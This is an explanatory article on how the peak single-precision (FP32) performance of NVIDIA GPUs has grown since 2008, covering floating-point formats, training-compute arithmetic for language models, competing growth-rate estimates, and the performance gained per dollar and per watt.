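# The growth of GPU single-precision compute and its role in the progress of large language models

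## What is single-precision compute, and why do language models need so much of it?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. Companies first developed GPUs to draw video games and other graphics. Scientists began to run simulations on them in the mid-2000s, and AI developers now use them to train most large language models. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Single-precision compute is arithmetic on 32-bit numbers. The top speed at which GPUs do this arithmetic has risen exponentially for two decades, and people often cite this rise as a cause of language models' recent progress.

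How much of that progress did faster chips cause, and how much came from other changes over the same period, such as lower-precision number formats, bigger clusters of chips, longer training runs and better methods?

### How 32 bits hold a number

A computer keeps every number as a row of bits, each of them 0 or 1. Floating point is scientific notation in base two. An astronomer writes 384,000 as 3.84 × 10^5; a processor writes 6.5 as 1.625 × 2^2. The single-precision format, FP32 for short, has room for such a number in three fields:

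- 1 bit for the sign;
- 8 bits for the exponent (the 2 in 2^2);
- 23 bits for the fraction (the .625 in 1.625).

The 1 in front of the point needs no bit, because in base two the leading digit of any ordinary number is 1. Exponents can be negative, so the hardware adds 127 before storing them, and the exponent 2 sits in memory as 129. To read the number back, the chip computes

value = (−1)^sign × 1.fraction × 2^(stored exponent − 127).

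*Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024) explains that a format's exponent bits set its range and its fraction bits set its precision. Single precision (FP32) has eight exponent bits, which cover magnitudes from about 1.2 × 10^−38 to 3.4 × 10^38, and 23 fraction bits, which give roughly seven decimal digits. FP32 can hold 16,777,216 exactly, but 16,777,217 falls between two storable values, so the chip has to round it. Every addition and multiplication ends with this kind of rounding. Some scientific simulations cannot tolerate the accumulated error and use 64 bits (FP64). Neural networks tolerate it so well that developers now train language models mostly in formats of 16 bits or fewer.

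### Amounts and speeds

One addition or multiplication of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP measure an amount of work, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measure speed, like kilometres and kilometres per hour. Sources write these units inconsistently. NVIDIA's product page for the H100, a data-centre GPU, uses "teraFLOPS" for a speed, while OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), uses "flops" for a total. Older papers also measure work in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s does in a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

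The speed on a data sheet is a peak, and anyone can recompute it:

peak FLOP/s = cores × 2 operations per cycle × clock rate.

The 2 is there because each core multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third in a single clock cycle, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, describe. Take the H100 in its SXM version, which mounts directly on a server board. According to NVIDIA (2022), it has 132 blocks called streaming multiprocessors with 128 FP32 cores in each, so 16,896 cores. Their clock runs at up to 1.98 GHz, or 1.98 billion cycles per second. The product is

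16,896 × 2 × 1.98 × 10^9 ≈ 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s,

or 67 TFLOP/s (one TFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s), which is the figure on the product page. NVIDIA's announcement in 2022 had given a preliminary 60 TFLOP/s for the same number of cores. Since the core count did not change, the difference comes down to the clock.

The clock is also the first reason real programs fall short of the peak. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, sampled the clock speed a thousand times a second while an H100 multiplied large 16-bit matrices. The units that do this work can run at 1,830 MHz, but limits on power and heat held the chip to an average of 1,352 MHz. That removed about a quarter of the theoretical speed, before counting any software inefficiency.

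### Why a GPU does this faster than a CPU

The central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer has a modest number of cores, each designed to run a few sequences of instructions as quickly as possible. Much of the chip is circuitry that predicts the next instruction and stores data likely to be needed soon. A GPU uses more of its area for arithmetic. In NVIDIA's designs, 32 parallel threads of a program execute the same instruction on different data, so one set of control circuits serves many arithmetic units.

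This works only if the job splits into thousands of identical, independent steps. If each step needs the result of the previous one, almost all of the H100's cores sit idle, and a CPU would finish sooner. GPUs are also expensive and use a lot of power. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared NVIDIA's B300 with Intel's and AMD's top server and workstation CPUs of 2025 and found that the GPU drew 2.2 to 3.1 times as much power and cost almost five times as much.

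Matrix multiplication is close to the ideal job for a GPU because each entry of the result can be computed independently. Multiplying a table of M rows and K columns by one of K rows and N columns gives M × N entries. Each entry takes K multiplications and about K additions, so the whole calculation takes about 2MNK FLOP. Multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows each produces 16.8 million entries and takes 137 billion FLOP, which an H100 at its FP32 peak would finish in two milliseconds.

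A second advantage is that few other calculations reuse their data so heavily. The two inputs and the result contain only about 50 million numbers in total, so the chip performs about 2,700 operations for every number it moves to or from memory. This helps because moving data is slow compared with arithmetic.

### What a language model computes

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The length of that list is the model's width. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and a feed-forward step then transforms each list separately. Both steps multiply the lists by large matrices of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

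*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) counts these parameters. In a standard layer of width d, the attention step has four d × d matrices and the feed-forward step has two d × 4d matrices, for a total of 12d² parameters. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which gives 12 × 96 × 12,288² ≈ 174 billion. These matrices therefore hold nearly all of the model's parameters, which number about 175 billion. Most of the rest are in the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers.

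Other operations, such as rescaling the lists between steps, add little computation. Pedersen and colleagues cite a count in which matrix multiplications make up 99.8 percent of the FLOP in one kind of transformer layer. In training, the software also stacks the lists for thousands of tokens into one matrix and processes them together, and multiplications this large keep a GPU busy.

### Two rules of thumb

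As a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Running a trained model with N parameters therefore takes about 2N FLOP for each token it reads or writes.

Training adds a backward pass. After each prediction the software works out how much every parameter contributed to the error, so that it can adjust them all. At every matrix it has to compute two things: how the error depends on the parameters, and how it depends on the numbers that came in from the layer below. Each takes about as many operations as the forward pass did. The backward pass thus costs 4N per token, the two passes together cost 6N, and a training run over D tokens costs

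training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, this comes to

6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

OpenAI's table uses a more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters and gives a total of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One H100 running continuously at its FP32 peak would take about 149 years to perform that many operations.

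The total is so large because it depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, and both are large. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 125 million parameters, was trained on the same 300 billion tokens as the largest and took about 1,400 times less compute. Developers have reason to increase both numbers together, because Kaplan and colleagues found diminishing returns when they enlarged the model or the data while holding the other fixed. Making both ten times larger takes a hundred times as much compute.

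Generating a token takes little compute compared with training the model. GPT-3 needs about 350 billion FLOP per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP, or about five seconds on an H100 at peak FP32 speed. Training takes 6ND FLOP and each token processed in use takes 2N, so running a model has taken as much compute as training it once the model has processed 3D tokens, three times the number it was trained on. For GPT-3, that is 900 billion tokens.

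Both rules leave out the work of comparing each token with the tokens before it in the attention step. This work involves no parameters, but it grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues' formula increases the 2N by a fraction equal to context length / (12 × width). For GPT-3, which reads at most 2,048 tokens at a time, that is 1.4 percent. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) likewise reports that a thinned-out form of attention saves almost no compute in models above 100 billion parameters, because the feed-forward layers take most of it. At 100,000 tokens, the same formula would add 68 percent for a model of GPT-3's width, so the simple rule would seriously undercount the compute.

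Newer mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, so N must count only the active ones, and it is easy to get that count wrong. Pedersen and colleagues describe a training run on 288 GPUs in which the software reported 54 percent of the chips' peak, while hardware counters measured 26 percent. The software calculated FLOPs as if the experts worked on lists of 2,048 numbers, but the model's designers had cut them to 512, so the FLOP count was inflated about threefold.

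Many developers do not publish N and D. In those cases, the research group Epoch AI estimates total compute from the number of chips, how long they ran and how fast they are, a method it described in *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022). This requires guessing what share of peak speed the run achieved, and sometimes which model of chip it used, so these estimates are less certain than the figure for GPT-3.

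### Why FP32 became the yardstick

Comparing chips across twenty years requires a speed that manufacturers reported throughout, and FP32 is the best candidate. Del Sozzo and colleagues gathered data on 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, from the first generation in 2006 to the models of 2025. The earliest could do floating-point arithmetic only in 32 bits. NVIDIA added support for FP64 in 2008 and for 16-bit numbers in 2016. For older chips without 16-bit support, the team uses the FP32 speed in place of a 16-bit figure.

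FP64 has nearly as long a record as FP32, but it is a poor measure of general progress because NVIDIA varies the number of FP64 cores by target market. One chip from its 2020 generation has 32 FP64 cores per streaming multiprocessor, while another has 2. Epoch AI maintains a dataset of more than 180 AI chips, drawn mostly from data sheets. It leaves many columns blank where a figure is missing or does not apply.

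Comparisons over time use theoretical peak performance because no benchmark or AI model has results for every GPU since 2007. The peak can be calculated from a chip's design and means the same thing in each year.

A GPU's "32-bit" speed can mean the speed of its general-purpose cores or that of its tensor cores, which are separate units for multiplying matrices. Since 2020, the tensor cores in NVIDIA's GPUs have accepted FP32 numbers and processed them at reduced precision, in a format called TF32. On the H100, the tensor cores reach 494.5 TFLOP/s in this format, more than seven times the 67 TFLOP/s of the general-purpose cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues count TF32 speed as FP32 performance. A trend line for the general-purpose cores alone excludes it and therefore rises more slowly.

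## How fast has the peak single-precision performance of GPUs grown?

In June 2008 NVIDIA released the GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card that could perform 0.62 trillion single-precision operations per second. Rubin, NVIDIA's 2026 data-centre GPU, can perform 130 trillion. That is a 210-fold rise in 18 years, or about 35 percent a year, which doubles performance every 2.3 years.

Estimates of the growth rate from larger samples of chips range from 20 to 58 percent a year. Over a decade, the lower rate multiplies performance by six and the higher one by almost a hundred. The estimates differ mostly because they define single-precision operations differently, and in particular because some count TF32, the 19-bit format of the tensor cores.

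### The record, chip by chip

In the table, FP32 vector performance is the peak speed of a GPU's general-purpose cores alone. The last column gives the peak speed of the tensor cores in TF32, which NVIDIA introduced with the A100.

| Year | NVIDIA GPU | FP32 vector performance (TFLOP/s) | TF32 on tensor cores (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | GeForce GTX 280 | 0.62 | – |
| 2012 | K20X | 3.9 | – |
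| 2016 | P100 | 10.6 | – |
| 2017 | V100 | 15.7 | – |
| 2020 | A100 | 19.5 | 156 |
| 2022 | H100 | 67 | 495 |
| 2024 | B200 and GB200 (Blackwell) | 62 to 90 | 1,100 to 1,200 |
| 2025 | Blackwell Ultra | 80 | about 1,200 |
| 2026 | Rubin | 130 | 2,000 |

The Rubin figures come from NVIDIA's product page. The rest of the table relies on Epoch AI's dataset of chip specifications, which rounds to two digits. For three of the chips, multiplying the number of cores by the clock rate, and then by two because each core does two operations per cycle, gives a third digit. The P100 has 3,584 cores at 1.48 GHz, which gives 10.6 TFLOP/s. The V100's 5,120 cores at 1.53 GHz give 15.7, and the A100's 6,912 cores at 1.41 GHz give 19.5.

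The figures for Blackwell are less certain. Epoch AI's dataset lists 62 TFLOP/s for the B200, 90 for a GPU of the same generation in a GB200 server, and 80 for Blackwell Ultra. NVIDIA runs the same silicon at different clock rates in different servers, but the 45 percent gap between the first two figures is large for clock rates alone to explain, and one of the figures may be preliminary. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that NVIDIA's public documents for Blackwell are less complete than those for earlier generations and cover mainly AI performance, so they inferred the features of single GPUs from the specifications of multi-GPU servers.

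Progress was also uneven. FP32 vector performance rose by only 24 percent in the three years between the V100 and the A100, then more than tripled in a little over two years with the H100. It rose another 19 percent in the three years to Blackwell Ultra, and 63 percent in about one year to Rubin. A growth rate calculated from two chips therefore depends heavily on which two are compared. The rate was 8 percent a year from 2017 to 2020 and 69 percent a year from 2020 to 2022. This is why researchers fit a trend to many chips at once.

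### Fitting a growth rate

If performance grows exponentially, it multiplies by the same factor every year:

performance = α × e^(βt),

where t is the year, α sets the starting level and β sets the pace. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides turns the curve into a straight line:

ln(performance) = ln(α) + βt.

A standard regression then finds the line that minimises the squared vertical distances to the chips. Its slope β converts into the two numbers that people usually quote:

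annual growth = e^β − 1,
doubling time = ln(2) / β.

Del Sozzo and colleagues' slope for FP32 is about 0.415, which gives annual growth of e^0.415 − 1 = 51.4 percent and a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.415 = 1.67 years. On the logarithmic scale, a chip at twice the speed of the trend also lies the same distance above the line in 2008 as in 2025, whereas on an ordinary scale the newest and fastest chips would almost entirely determine the fit.

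The main estimates are these:

| Estimate | Chips | What counts as FP32 | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 45 AI accelerators | General-purpose cores | 35% | 2.3 years |
| Epoch AI, later figure | About 170 AI accelerators | General-purpose cores | 28% | 2.8 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs | TF32 where a chip has it | 51.4% | 1.67 years |
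| Del Sozzo and colleagues, fastest chip of each year | 18 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs | TF32 where a chip has it | 57.8% | 1.5 years |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which covers chips that researchers had used in notable machine-learning experiments since 2010. Epoch AI also analysed 1,948 GPUs of all kinds released between 2006 and 2021. These were slower on average but improved at nearly the same pace, so the choice of AI chips did not produce the trend. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the 28 percent figure to Epoch AI and compare it with their own result. When Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it gave an even lower figure of about 20 percent a year for raw operations per second, excluding gains from tensor cores or shorter number formats.

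Epoch AI's 2023 estimate has a 90 percent interval of 2.1 to 2.6 years for the doubling time, or growth of 31 to 39 percent a year. The researchers drew a thousand random samples from their list of chips, allowing repeats, fitted a line to each and kept the middle 90 percent of the results. Del Sozzo and colleagues used the regression's standard error instead. In their data, time accounts for 88 percent of the variation in log performance across 102 chips, which implies a 90 percent interval of roughly 48 to 55 percent a year.

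The two ranges are too far apart for chance in the selection of chips to explain the difference. If anything, the ranges are too narrow. Del Sozzo and colleagues' 102 GPUs belong to only twelve designs, and many are close variants of one another, so treating each as a separate observation makes the trend look more certain than it is.

### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI defines its FP32 column as performance on non-tensor operations and records TF32 separately, whereas Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT count TF32 as FP32. The MIT sample contains only NVIDIA's data-centre products, while Epoch AI's includes chips by Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and others.

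All nine chips in the first table are from NVIDIA, so they can be used to separate the effect of number format from that of vendor choice. A line fitted to their FP32 vector performance rises by between 31 and 32 percent a year, whichever Blackwell figure is used. Replacing the last five values with TF32 speeds raises the growth to about 60 percent. Both fits use the same chips and years, so the whole difference comes from the number format. The first result is close to Epoch AI's estimates, and the second is close to Del Sozzo and colleagues' 57.8 percent for the fastest chip of each year. The choice of vendors explains only a few percentage points.

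In the decade from the P100 to Rubin, performance on the general-purpose cores grew from 10.6 to 130 TFLOP/s, a 12-fold gain, or 28 percent a year. If we count Rubin's 2,000 TFLOP/s of TF32 instead, the gain is about 190-fold, or 69 percent a year.

A specification table published by the hardware news site Wccftech gives an intermediate figure for Rubin of 400 TFLOP/s under "FP32 SGEMM", the usual name for single-precision matrix multiplication. This is three times what the general-purpose cores can do, so the tensor cores presumably perform the calculation, using several low-precision multiplications to emulate a more precise one. By this measure, performance grew 38-fold over the decade, or 44 percent a year.

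Whether matrix units are counted can change which company is ahead. In Epoch AI's data, AMD's MI325X of 2024 reaches 160 TFLOP/s on its general-purpose cores, twice as much as NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra. Del Sozzo and colleagues, who count the matrix units, find that NVIDIA's 32-bit performance in 2025 was 7.15 times AMD's.

#### The case for counting TF32

Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that general-purpose cores and tensor cores share limited space on a chip, so giving more area to tensor cores leaves NVIDIA less for everything else. A trend that covers only the general-purpose cores reflects the performance they lose but omits what the tensor cores add. Including tensor cores also makes practical sense because they can do the matrix multiplications that make up most of a language model's work.

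They also defend their narrow sample. NVIDIA has more than 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs, and an unweighted regression across all vendors gives a chip with very few sales as much influence as the H100. Some of the chips in Epoch AI's list were never meant for FP32 work. Meta's MTIA v2, an in-house AI chip from 2024, has an FP32 speed of 2.8 TFLOP/s, less than the K20X had in 2012. Intel's Gaudi3, from the same year, reaches 14 TFLOP/s. Such chips lower the trend line even though they are fast in the formats their buyers use. They may be one reason Epoch AI's estimate fell from 35 to 28 percent as its database grew.

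#### The case for keeping the formats apart

TF32 has only 10 fraction bits, so it keeps about three decimal digits of each input instead of FP32's seven. A trend that uses FP32 until 2019 and TF32 from 2020 therefore mixes two levels of precision, and the A100's eightfold jump from 19.5 TFLOP/s in FP32 to 156 TFLOP/s in TF32 comes partly from less exact arithmetic. The jump does not speed up climate simulations or any step of a program that is not a matrix multiplication.

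There are also good reasons to keep many vendors in the sample. If the data covers only one company, its product decisions can be mistaken for a general trend in technology. NVIDIA's catalogue also leaves out some AI hardware, such as Google's own chips, which Google uses to train its models.

TF32 performance rose from 156 TFLOP/s on the A100 to 2,000 TFLOP/s on Rubin, or about 53 percent a year over six years. This weakens the objection that the steep trend in the MIT estimate is an artefact of a single jump caused by the switch to TF32. If it were, growth would have slowed once every chip had TF32.

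Single-precision performance in the strict sense has grown by roughly 30 percent a year. The speed at which chips multiply matrices supplied as 32-bit numbers has grown by about 50 to 60 percent a year. Neither figure includes the 16-bit and 8-bit formats, whose speed has grown faster still.

Since the A100, NVIDIA's tensor cores have also had a feature called sparsity, which doubles their theoretical speed by skipping part of the work when at least two of every four neighbouring values in a matrix are zero. Counting this speedup raises Del Sozzo and colleagues' FP32 growth rate from 51 to 61 percent a year. Ordinary matrices in a language model do not have that pattern of zeros, so the lower rate is more useful. Data sheets do not always make clear whether a figure includes sparsity, so readers who compare two chips should check that both figures are for dense matrices. NVIDIA's figure of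 2,000 TFLOP/s for Rubin is for dense matrices.

### A plateau from the H100 to Blackwell Ultra

FP32 vector performance on NVIDIA's flagship chips grew only about 6 percent a year between 2022 and 2025, from 67 TFLOP/s on the H100 to 80 on Blackwell Ultra. The H200, which followed in 2024, matched the H100, and the B200 was slower than both if its figure of 62 TFLOP/s is right. Growth of 28 percent a year would have brought performance to about 140 TFLOP/s by 2025.

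NVIDIA could have built a flagship with higher FP32 performance, since some of its other chips were already faster. Its RTX 4090, a gaming card, reached 83 TFLOP/s in 2022, and the L40, a data-centre card designed partly for graphics, reached 91. AMD's MI300X reached 160 TFLOP/s at the end of 2023, more than the 130 that NVIDIA's Rubin reached three years later. Meanwhile, the TF32 speed of NVIDIA's flagships more than doubled. NVIDIA was concentrating on matrix arithmetic, which was what its customers were buying the chips for.

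FP64 performance followed a similar but worse trend. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that, on NVIDIA's best chips, it peaked at 67 TFLOP/s with the H100 and then declined. Rubin reaches 33 TFLOP/s.

Epoch AI's 2023 study, whose newest GPUs included the H100 and L40, ended before the plateau was visible, so part of the fall in estimated growth from 35 to 28 percent may reflect a real slowdown. Rubin raises the trend again. Because the steps are this large, one more chip generation can change a short-run growth rate by several percentage points.

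### Comparison with Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of about 41 percent a year. The FP32 performance of GPUs can grow faster than this if designers make better use of the transistors, or slower if they use them for something other than FP32.

Epoch AI estimated a doubling time of 2.3 years in 2023 and called it closely in line with Moore's law, though it is slightly slower. An older estimate that Epoch AI cites, by Su and colleagues in 2017, was 2.4 years for the period from 2006 to 2017. Del Sozzo and colleagues conclude that GPUs have overtaken Moore's law. Both conclusions are right for the quantities measured. Doubling every two years would give a 32-fold gain over the ten years from the P100 to Rubin. The actual gain was 12-fold for FP32 vector performance and 190-fold for TF32.

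The fastest of these trends was in 16-bit performance, which grew by 68.7 percent a year among the best chips of each year. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that this is slightly less than the growth of Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s.

### Performance per dollar

A faster chip helps a developer less if its price rises as quickly as its speed. Price-performance accounts for this by measuring peak FLOP/s per dollar of purchase price.

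The older estimates are mostly for FP32. Epoch AI studied 470 GPU models from 2006 to 2021 and found that price-performance doubled about every 2.5 years. The doubling time was 2.1 years for the models used in machine learning research and almost 3 years for the fastest GPUs on the market. Epoch AI's 2023 study again found 2.1 years for AI chips, but it used only 33 prices, so the uncertainty interval was wide, from 1.6 to 2.9 years. The chip with the best FP32 price-performance in that study was a gaming card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX. Developers do not build large clusters from gaming cards, partly because the cards lack the fast links that let data-centre chips work together.

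Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP32 performance per dollar grew 31 percent a year, again counting TF32, and they give Epoch AI's figure as 30 percent. They also discuss work by the economist Martin Baily and colleagues, who found that the cost of a TFLOP/s fell 24 percent a year, which means a dollar bought 32 percent more performance each year. These three estimates are similar even though the groups' estimates of performance growth differ widely. The chips Del Sozzo and colleagues studied rose in price by 14.8 percent a year, which offset much of their faster performance growth, while Baily and colleagues looked at GPUs of all classes and found that prices hardly changed. The agreement is partly coincidental, since the three groups treat inflation and tensor cores differently.

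Prices are also the weakest data in this field. NVIDIA usually announces no retail price for its best data-centre chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to drop a third of their GPUs because they could not find a price. They did find prices for the fastest chips of each year, which range from $1,300 to $55,000 and grew by 22.7 percent a year before adjusting for inflation.

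How much flagship chips have improved in performance per dollar depends on the number format. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the P100 cost $5,700 in 2016 and the H100 cost $34,000 in 2022, yet the H100 performs 17 times as much computation per dollar. That figure must refer to lower-precision formats, because FP32 vector performance rose 6.3-fold between the two chips while the price rose sixfold, so a dollar bought about the same FP32 performance in both years. The format also matters when reading charts such as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which plots 32-bit performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation. A note to the chart points out that AI training typically uses faster, lower-precision calculations, and that electricity and cooling are not included.

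#### The trend since 2023

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives the current rate as 49 percent a year since 2023, a doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format and takes the highest result, so this is not a measure of FP32 performance. A chip that does 1,000 TFLOP/s in 16 bits and 2,000 in 8 bits gets the same score for both, so halving the number of bits raises the score only if the speed more than doubles.

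Epoch AI's method also differs from the earlier studies in weighting each chip by the money spent on it. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total performance of all the chips sold by what buyers paid for them. The calculation covers 24 chips and 12 quarters, up to the end of 2025, in constant dollars. Performance per dollar rose from 5.6 × 10^11 to 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. The 90 percent interval for the growth rate is 36 to 66 percent.

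The range is wide because growth was irregular. From early 2023 to the middle of 2024, performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year. Then buyers switched to Blackwell, and it roughly doubled in a year. One change of generation is weak evidence of a lasting acceleration, and *What you need to know about AI chips* still gives the pace since the early 2010s as a doubling every 2.5 years.

Part of the gain comes from chip prices rather than new technology. Epoch AI assumes that the price of an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. It also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes them look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100, but NVIDIA received most of the spending, so its chips largely determine the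 average.

The GB300, a Blackwell Ultra product, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did after inflation and has about 200 times its performance in bit-operations, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. FP32 vector performance per dollar rose only about 40 percent in the nine years between them. Epoch AI's price ratio implies that the GB300 costs a little over $40,000. At that price, it provides roughly a quarter less FP32 vector performance per dollar than an H100 did at its 2025 price.

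### Performance per watt

The power draw of data-centre GPUs has also grown. The Tesla C870 of 2007, the earliest chip in Del Sozzo and colleagues' dataset, was rated at 171 watts, and the B300 of 2025 is rated at 1,100. Rated power grew by 8.6 percent a year for each year's fastest chip and by 4.6 percent a year across all 102 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* reports guidance of about 1,800 watts per GPU for Rubin.

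Efficiency improved because power rose much more slowly than speed. Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that FP32 vector performance per watt doubled every 3.0 years (interval 2.7 to 3.3), which is growth of 26 percent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues' growth rates for speed and power imply about 45 percent a year when TF32 is included. For 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found a doubling every two years. Epoch AI's chip overview of November 2026 repeats the 40 percent figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, because growth of 40 percent a year doubles efficiency in about two years, and a 2.7-year doubling time means growth of 29 percent a year.

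Whole machines have improved at a similar rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance per watt of AI supercomputers rose by 34 percent a year, almost entirely because operators installed more efficient chips. The power these systems needed still doubled every year.

Studies disagree on whether performance per watt has grown faster than performance per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that it has grown considerably faster, and they expect chip purchases to make up a growing share of lifetime cost and electricity a shrinking share. Epoch AI, which looked at AI chips from many vendors, found that the two have improved at about the same rate, so watts per dollar of spending have stayed roughly flat. This disagreement, like the one about speed, arises at least partly because the steep price increases of NVIDIA's data-centre chips carry more weight in one dataset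 than in the other.

The newest flagship GPUs are less efficient in FP32 vector performance than the L40 of 2022, which reached 302 billion operations per second per watt. Blackwell Ultra reaches about 73 billion, and Rubin about 72 billion if it draws 1,800 watts. The older A100 reaches 49 billion at its rated 400 watts.

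## What made GPUs faster, and how much further can they go?

Each core in NVIDIA's GPUs has done two operations per clock cycle since 2006, so every gain in FP32 vector performance since then has come from more cores or a faster clock. Between the P100 of 2016 and the H100 of 2022, the number of cores grew by a factor of 4.7, from 3,584 to 16,896, and the peak clock speed by a factor of 1.34, from 1.48 to 1.98 GHz. Multiplied together, these account for the full 6.3-fold gain, from 10.6 to 67 TFLOP/s.

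### Where the extra cores came from

Cores consist of transistors, the microscopic switches that manufacturers etch into a piece of silicon called a die. The number of cores on a chip depends on three things:

cores = die area × transistors per mm² ÷ transistors per core.

The last term divides all the transistors on the chip by the number of FP32 cores, so it includes transistors in memory, control circuits and tensor cores.

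| NVIDIA GPU | Die area (mm²) | Transistors (billions) | FP32 cores | Transistors per core (millions) | Peak clock (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K40 (2013) | 551 | 7.1 | 2,880 | 2.5 | 0.88 |
| M40 (2015) | 601 | 8.0 | 3,072 | 2.6 | 1.11 |
| P100 (2016) | 610 | 15.3 | 3,584 | 4.3 | 1.48 |
| V100 (2017) | 815 | 21.1 | 5,120 | 4.1 | 1.53 |
| A100 (2020) | 826 | 54.2 | 6,912 | 7.8 | 1.41 |
| H100 (2022) | 814 | 80 | 16,896 | 4.7 | 1.98 |

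The first three rows come from NVIDIA's *Inside Pascal* (2016), and the V100 and A100 die areas come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*.

The P100 has 25 million transistors per square millimetre. The H100 has 98 million, according to the hardware database TechPowerUp, or 3.9 times as many. The H100's die is also 1.33 times as large, but each core uses 1.11 times as many transistors, so the number of cores rose by a factor of 3.9 × 1.33 ÷ 1.11, or 4.7. On a logarithmic scale, denser transistors account for about 74 percent of the total gain in speed, the larger die for 16 percent and the faster clock for 16 percent, while the extra transistors per core offset 6 percent. The smaller transistors' share is somewhat higher than this, because NVIDIA credits the newer manufacturing process with part of the rise in clock rate.

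The table also helps explain why progress was uneven. The P100 has almost twice as many transistors as the M40 but only 17 percent more FP32 cores, partly because NVIDIA increased the number of 64-bit cores from 96 to 1,792. The A100 has 2.5 times the transistor density of the V100 but only 35 percent more FP32 cores, and its clock is slower. NVIDIA used much of the new silicon for tensor cores and on-chip memory. For the H100, it doubled the number of FP32 cores in each streaming multiprocessor from 64 to 128, which allowed FP32 performance to more than triple with only 1.5 times as many transistors.

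### Why the clock contributed so little

Until the mid-2000s, processors became faster largely because their clocks did. This was possible because of Dennard scaling, named after Robert Dennard, who described it with colleagues at IBM in 1974. The power that a transistor uses for switching is roughly proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × clock rate.

Suppose engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and lower its voltage by the same factor, k. Its capacitance also falls by a factor of k, and it can switch k times faster. Its power is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency, so it changes by a factor of (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k². Since k² times as many transistors now fit into the same area, a square millimetre of chip gives off no more heat than before. With k = 1.4, each generation offered twice as many transistors, running 40 percent faster, for the same power.

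This ended when voltages could fall no further, because at very low voltages a transistor doesn't switch off properly and leaks current all the time. If the voltage stays fixed, the same shrink leaves each transistor's power unchanged, because (1/k) × 1 × k = 1, so twice as many transistors produce twice the heat. Designers therefore stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to add cores.

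GPU clock speeds had some room to rise because they started out low. FP32 performance grew 2.1-fold from the K40 to the P100, and a 1.7-fold faster clock contributed more to that gain than the extra cores did. But a faster clock uses more power. NVIDIA sold the P100 in two versions with the same number of cores, one running at up to 1.30 GHz on 250 watts and the other at up to 1.48 GHz on 300 watts. The faster version delivers 14 percent more FLOP/s but uses 20 percent more power.

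Higher power limits account for part of the progress. The H100 draws 700 watts, 2.3 times as much as the faster version of the P100, and performs 2.7 times as many operations per joule. Multiplied together, these two factors again give the 6.3-fold gain. A standard plug-in card can draw only about 300 watts, and 60 of the 102 GPUs that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied are rated between 200 and 300 watts. NVIDIA's flagships can draw more because they mount directly on a server board, with their own power supply and cooling. Since the H100, power has grown faster than FP32 performance. If Rubin draws 1,800 watts, it uses 2.6 times the H100's power for 1.9 times its FP32 speed.

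### Why Blackwell and Rubin have two dies

Die area stopped growing in 2017. A lithography machine prints chips by shining light through a patterned mask, called a reticle, onto a silicon wafer, one section at a time. Each exposure covers at most 26 by 33 millimetres, so a single die can be no larger than 858 mm². The V100, A100 and H100 all use about 95 percent of this reticle limit.

Dies of this size are also hard to make without defects. NVIDIA puts 18,432 FP32 cores on the H100's die but sells the chip with 16,896 active, so a die with a few faulty cores is still usable. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that two smaller dies would usually give a better yield than one large die of the same total area.

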